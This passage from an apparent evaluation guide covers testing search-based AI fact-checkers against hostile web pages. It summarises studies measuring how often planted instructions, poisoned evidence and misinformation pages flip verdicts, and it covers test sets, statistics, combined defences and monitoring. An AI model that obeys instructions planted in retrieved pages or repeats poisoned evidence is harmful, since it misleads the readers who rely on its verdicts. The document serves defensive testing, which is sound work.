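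Results from tests with live search are harder to reproduce. In three tables, Dong and colleagues report attack success rates of 77.8%, 74.6% and 66.6% for what appears to be the same set-up. They don't explain the differences, but changes in the genuine search results may account for some of them.

A frozen collection gradually goes out of date, though, and it cannot show whether a hostile page would reach the top results of a real search engine. Live search also exposes the fact-checker to current page designs and to claims that nobody has written much about yet. When Dong and colleagues replaced Google with two other search services, attack success changed by less than three percentage points. Their program added the hostile page directly to the results, so the test did not measure which service is hardest to manipulate.

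Watching a fact-checker on the live web is a poor substitute for a controlled test. Dong and colleagues point out that failing to find a page with planted instructions doesn't show that the model would resist one. They also asked a small model 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, and 46 of its answers changed when it could search. Most of the changes made its answers more accepting of risky treatments, but without a controlled page, the researchers could not isolate the effect of unreliable sources.

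Frozen collections are better for comparing versions and defences. A smaller test with intercepted live results can show whether the findings still hold on today's web.

### Choices that change the score

The definition of success has a large effect. When He and colleagues attacked DEFAME on 269 claims, the attack success rate of 42.4% meant 114 reversals. The usual approximate 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n claims is

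p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which gives 42.4% ± 5.9 points, or about 36% to 48%. The system fail rate of 55.8% means that 150 verdicts were wrong and 119 remained correct. The difference is 36 claims that ended undecided. If the attacker only wants to prevent a correction, the right count is 150.

He and colleagues attacked only claims that DEFAME had already judged correctly, so these figures measure the damage from the attack, not the accuracy that readers would experience. Before the attack, DEFAME was right on 269 of 427 claims (63%). If the attack corrected none of its wrong verdicts, DEFAME would have been right on only 119 (28%) afterward. Wang and colleagues score every claim in their set, so their results include errors that the attack didn't cause.

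Choosing claims by a single clean run also admits some that the fact-checker got right by luck. If it gets a claim right in three runs out of four, that claim will probably enter the test, and the fact-checker will then get it wrong a quarter of the time without any attack. The tester can admit only claims that the fact-checker judged correctly in several clean runs, or compare the results under attack with those of a second clean run.

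The poisoning rate can make the same attack look larger or smaller. The five false sentences that Qazi and colleagues added per training claim made up 3.1% of one collection but 7.4% of the other, because the first holds about 154 genuine sentences per claim and the second 62. With the same retriever, the false sentences took up 17.4% and 35.2% of the top ten results, respectively. A test report should therefore give the number of hostile pages per claim and their share of the retrieved evidence, with the poisoning rate as an extra. Results for one, two, four and eight pages are more useful than a single figure, since many attackers will manage only one page.

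A fixed set of hostile pages is good for comparing versions of a system, but developers may end up tuning the defences to those pages. Qazi and colleagues tested their filter against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and they call a test with an adaptive attacker the most pressing next step. To run such a test, an operator can give people outside the development team a description of the defences and a set number of attempts, and publish that number with the result.

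The choice of attack can change which system looks best. Wang and colleagues tested four methods with one hostile document among three. A single judgement by DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate against altered facts, while building arguments for both sides worked best against documents in the style of PoisonedRAG, and a staged assessment worked best against planted instructions. On clean evidence, the four methods were only 6.5 points apart.

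### How many trials are enough

A fact-checker that resists every attack in a test can still be at serious risk. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 3%, so 100 trials without a success show only that the rate is probably below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes roughly 300 trials without a success. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

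Repeated runs of one claim are not independent, because a claim that fails once tends to fail again. Dong and colleagues ran 300 cases three times each, and treating these as 900 separate trials would overstate the precision of their results. A few runs per claim are enough to measure random variation. After that, the tester learns more by adding claims.

Comparing two versions requires similar care. When He and colleagues had DEFAME judge paraphrased claims, attack success fell from 42.4% to 39.4%. If the two results came from separate samples of 269 claims, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points, so a three-point drop would be weak evidence of a real difference. Since both tests used the same claims, a paired method can be more precise. He and colleagues used one such method, the paired bootstrap, to compare attacks. A program repeatedly draws a random sample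 of the claims, with some appearing more than once, and calculates both rates on it. If one version does better in nearly all the samples, the difference is unlikely to depend on a few claims.

### SafeSearch

*SafeSearch* tests how systems that search the web respond to one unreliable page. It contains 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, planted instructions and misinformation. A language model wrote each case, which consists of an innocent question, the bad outcome to test for, an outline of the unreliable page and a checklist for judging the reply.

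Dong and colleagues kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, produced the bad outcome with the page but not without it. Only 6.8% of the draft cases about planted instructions and 18.9% of those about misinformation passed. Because every remaining case had already fooled a small model, the success rates are probably higher than they would be for unreliable pages in general. The rates also depend on which model is used for selection. GPT-5-mini failed on 6.2% of the advertising cases that had fooled only Qwen3-8B, but on 30.9% of a smaller group that had also fooled GPT-5-mini itself at its lowest reasoning setting.

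In each test, the system received up to five genuine Google results followed by the unreliable page. The page appeared only in the first search, so that later searches could expose it. Dong and colleagues tested 17 models in two set-ups. In the first, the program searched once with the user's exact question. In the second, the model could make up to three searches of its own. They also tested five of the models in a deep-research program, which splits a question into parts and searches in rounds. The table gives the percentage of runs that produced the bad outcome.

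| Model | One fixed search | Model chooses its searches | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 70.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1 | 65.8 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9 | 4.9 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 | 18.4 | 5.0 | – |
| Average of all 17 models | 63.1 | 49.3 | – |

The average was 0.81% without the unreliable page, so the page caused nearly all of these failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 4.6%, when it chose its own searches. All these models date from 2024 or 2025.

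Misinformation was the most effective of the five risks. With one fixed search, it succeeded in 72.9% of runs on average, compared with 55.3% for planted instructions. For GPT-5 the figures were 35.6% and 5.0%, which fits the other evidence that newer models resist commands much better than false statements. But part of the difference may come from the questions. Two published examples ask about medicines whose names appear to be invented, so the test may partly measure what happens in a data void, where a search returns little or no genuine evidence.

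Extra searches reduced failures only when the program required the model to use them. GPT-4.1-mini failed in about 74% of runs whether it was allowed three, six or nine searches, apparently because it stopped early. When it had to use them all, the failure rate fell to 49.9% with three searches and 36.7% with nine. The test design favours this result because every search after the first returned only genuine pages. More attacks succeeded when the unreliable page appeared in the third search instead of the first. Extra searches should also help less if an attacker has prepared pages for several of the fact-checker's sub-questions.

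Warning the model about unreliable websites did little. Using GPT-4.1-mini as a separate filter roughly halved the attack success rate in the two systems tested, although it caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages. Warnings may work better elsewhere, since a longer security prompt clearly helped three models in product tests by Chen and colleagues, so an operator should test the exact wording on the chosen model.

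GPT-4.1-mini also judged the replies. On a sample of 200, it agreed with one human reviewer 96% of the time and with another 98% of the time. On another 500 replies, judges built on five models gave success rates between 45.0% and 47.6%. The choice of judge made little difference here, probably because the checklist specified what to look for.

Readers' satisfaction would be a poor warning sign of an attack. When models chose their own searches, their replies averaged 92.2 out of 100 on a separate rating of how helpful they seemed with the unreliable page, and 91.4 without it. Suspicion in the model's reasoning is not a dependable sign either. Attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded in 15% of runs where summaries of its reasoning included a discussion of source credibility, and 35% of runs where they did not. But attacks succeeded in 19% of runs where the summaries included a warning about the unreliable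 page, and 14% of the others.

### Choosing a test set

None of the available sets covers everything a fact-checker needs, because most were built to measure one part of the problem.

| Test set | Contents | Best use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 4,568 real claims with stored web evidence | Clean accuracy, and a realistic collection to copy and attack | The tester has to supply the hostile pages |
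| FEVER and similar sets | In FEVER, 185,000 claims rewritten from Wikipedia | Large tests on simple claims | Models may already know the answers |
| RAGuard | 2,648 political claims with Reddit documents | Control for ordinary misleading pages | Only true and false labels, and one subject area |
| SafeSearch | 300 questions with one unreliable page each | Comparing models and ways of searching | Questions instead of claims, with only 60 on misinformation |
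| GPE (2026) | 638 claims with three documents each, none to all of them hostile | Comparing ways of weighing evidence | No test of retrieval in the main results |
| Qazi and colleagues (2026) | Over 58,000 false sentences for two claim collections | Testing filters on fluent false evidence | One model wrote all the sentences |
| BrowseSafe++ (2026) | 38,675 pairs of pages, with and without an instruction | Testing instruction detectors | No verdicts |

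Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier fact-checking datasets with retrieval contain only evidence that agrees with the correct verdict. Their comparison leaves out AVeriTeC, whose collections, according to He and colleagues, include potentially distracting material. The criticism is fairer for FEVER, whose evidence comes from an edited encyclopedia.

GPE also labels the parts of some claims separately, which helps to find errors that the overall verdict doesn't show. On clean evidence, the best methods labelled 74% to 78% of these parts exactly right, but at most 54% of whole claims. A fact-checker that splits claims should save its answer to each sub-question so that editors can score each answer the same way.

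The best first test is probably AVeriTeC with hostile pages added to a copy of its evidence. The operator should also include some of the service's own recent claims, because published claims and their verdicts may be in the model's training data.

### Testing defences together

Testing each defence separately can give a wrong estimate of how often attacks succeed against the whole system. Suppose a filter misses 20% of hostile pages, and 10% of hostile pages mislead the model when there is no filter. If the two failures were independent, 2% of attacks would succeed. But if the pages that evade the filter are also the most persuasive, the figure could be as high as 10%.

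Defences can also undermine each other. The Harwick evidence is six to two against the claim. If a filter wrongly deletes two refuting passages, the vote becomes four to two, and if a hostile page then replaces a third, the vote is tied. Filters and voting therefore need testing together. Text cleaning and instruction detectors do too, because cleaning changes the detector's input. The rule for undecided verdicts needs testing with the editors who will handle them.

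Testing every combination of four defences takes 16 versions of the system. A smaller plan uses six: one with all the defences, one with none, and four that each leave out a single defence. If leaving out a defence doesn't change the results under attack, that defence may not be worth keeping.

The operator should measure how the defense affects results on clean claims, starting with accuracy. Qazi and colleagues ran their filter, GLAD, on clean collections with five random seeds and call the loss in performance negligible. The largest drop in F1 score was 0.012, from 0.574 to 0.562. But five runs are too few to rule out a small but real loss. Scores varied so much between runs that a drop of up to about 0.05 would also fit the data, if the runs are treated as independent.

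Undecided verdicts also create work for editors. If a filter adds two undecided verdicts per hundred claims, a service that checks 1,000 claims a day will send editors 20 more. At 15 minutes each, that is five hours of work a day. The operator should record how long the slowest 5% of checks take, as well as the typical check, because extra searches and second opinions tend to be needed for difficult claims.

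To measure cost, Wang and colleagues divide the tokens a method uses by its number of correct verdicts. This measure can mislead because it also rises when accuracy falls. When all three documents contained planted instructions, tokens per correct verdict for a single judgement by DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 2,000 to about 70,000, mainly because almost no verdicts were correct. Multiplying by accuracy gives tokens per claim, which rose only from about 1,050 to 1,330. For the staged method, STEEL, tokens per claim rose from about 1,500 to 7,600. An attacker could make STEEL about five times as expensive to run even without changing the verdict, so the operator may need a spending limit per claim.

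### Monitoring after release

A test covers only the attacks the tester thought of, so the operator also needs to watch for signs of attack once the fact-checker is in use.

Removing each source in turn shows which domains a verdict depends on. If one of them has never appeared in the logs, an editor should look at it. New domains are too common to flag on their own. To save money, the program can limit this check to contested claims and a random sample of the rest.

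A program can flag new pages that make the same statement and first appeared within a few days of one another. Such clusters are normal just after an event, so the program should compare the dates the pages first appeared with the date of the event.

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, describe measures of source diversity that an operator could adapt. They count the different domains behind an answer, D, and calculate how evenly the answer draws on them:

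evenness = −(sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln D,

where pᵢ is the share that comes from domain i. If seven of ten passages come from one domain and three others supply one each, the evenness is 0.68. Equal shares give 1, the maximum. A falling score shows that one site is becoming dominant, but an attacker with three domains and one passage on each would also score 1. A high score is reassuring only if the sites are independent.

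*Verdict changes on unchanged facts.* The operator can keep a set of claims whose facts are settled and have the fact-checker judge them again every week using live search. If there are 200 claims and 2% of the verdicts normally change between runs, four changes would be typical, and ten or more would happen by chance in fewer than one week in a hundred. An update to the model or the search service could cause the same jump, so the operator should check for updates before suspecting an attack.

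A program can find justifications that rest on one source by counting the sources each one cites, after merging pages that copy one another. Some sound verdicts depend on one source, such as a council's notice about its own bridge. A definite verdict that rests only on an unfamiliar site is a much stronger reason to hold publication until an editor has read the page.

When an editor confirms that a page is hostile, the operator should save a copy and add it to the frozen test collection, so that every later version of the fact-checker is tested against it before release. The operator should also correct any published verdicts that relied on the page.
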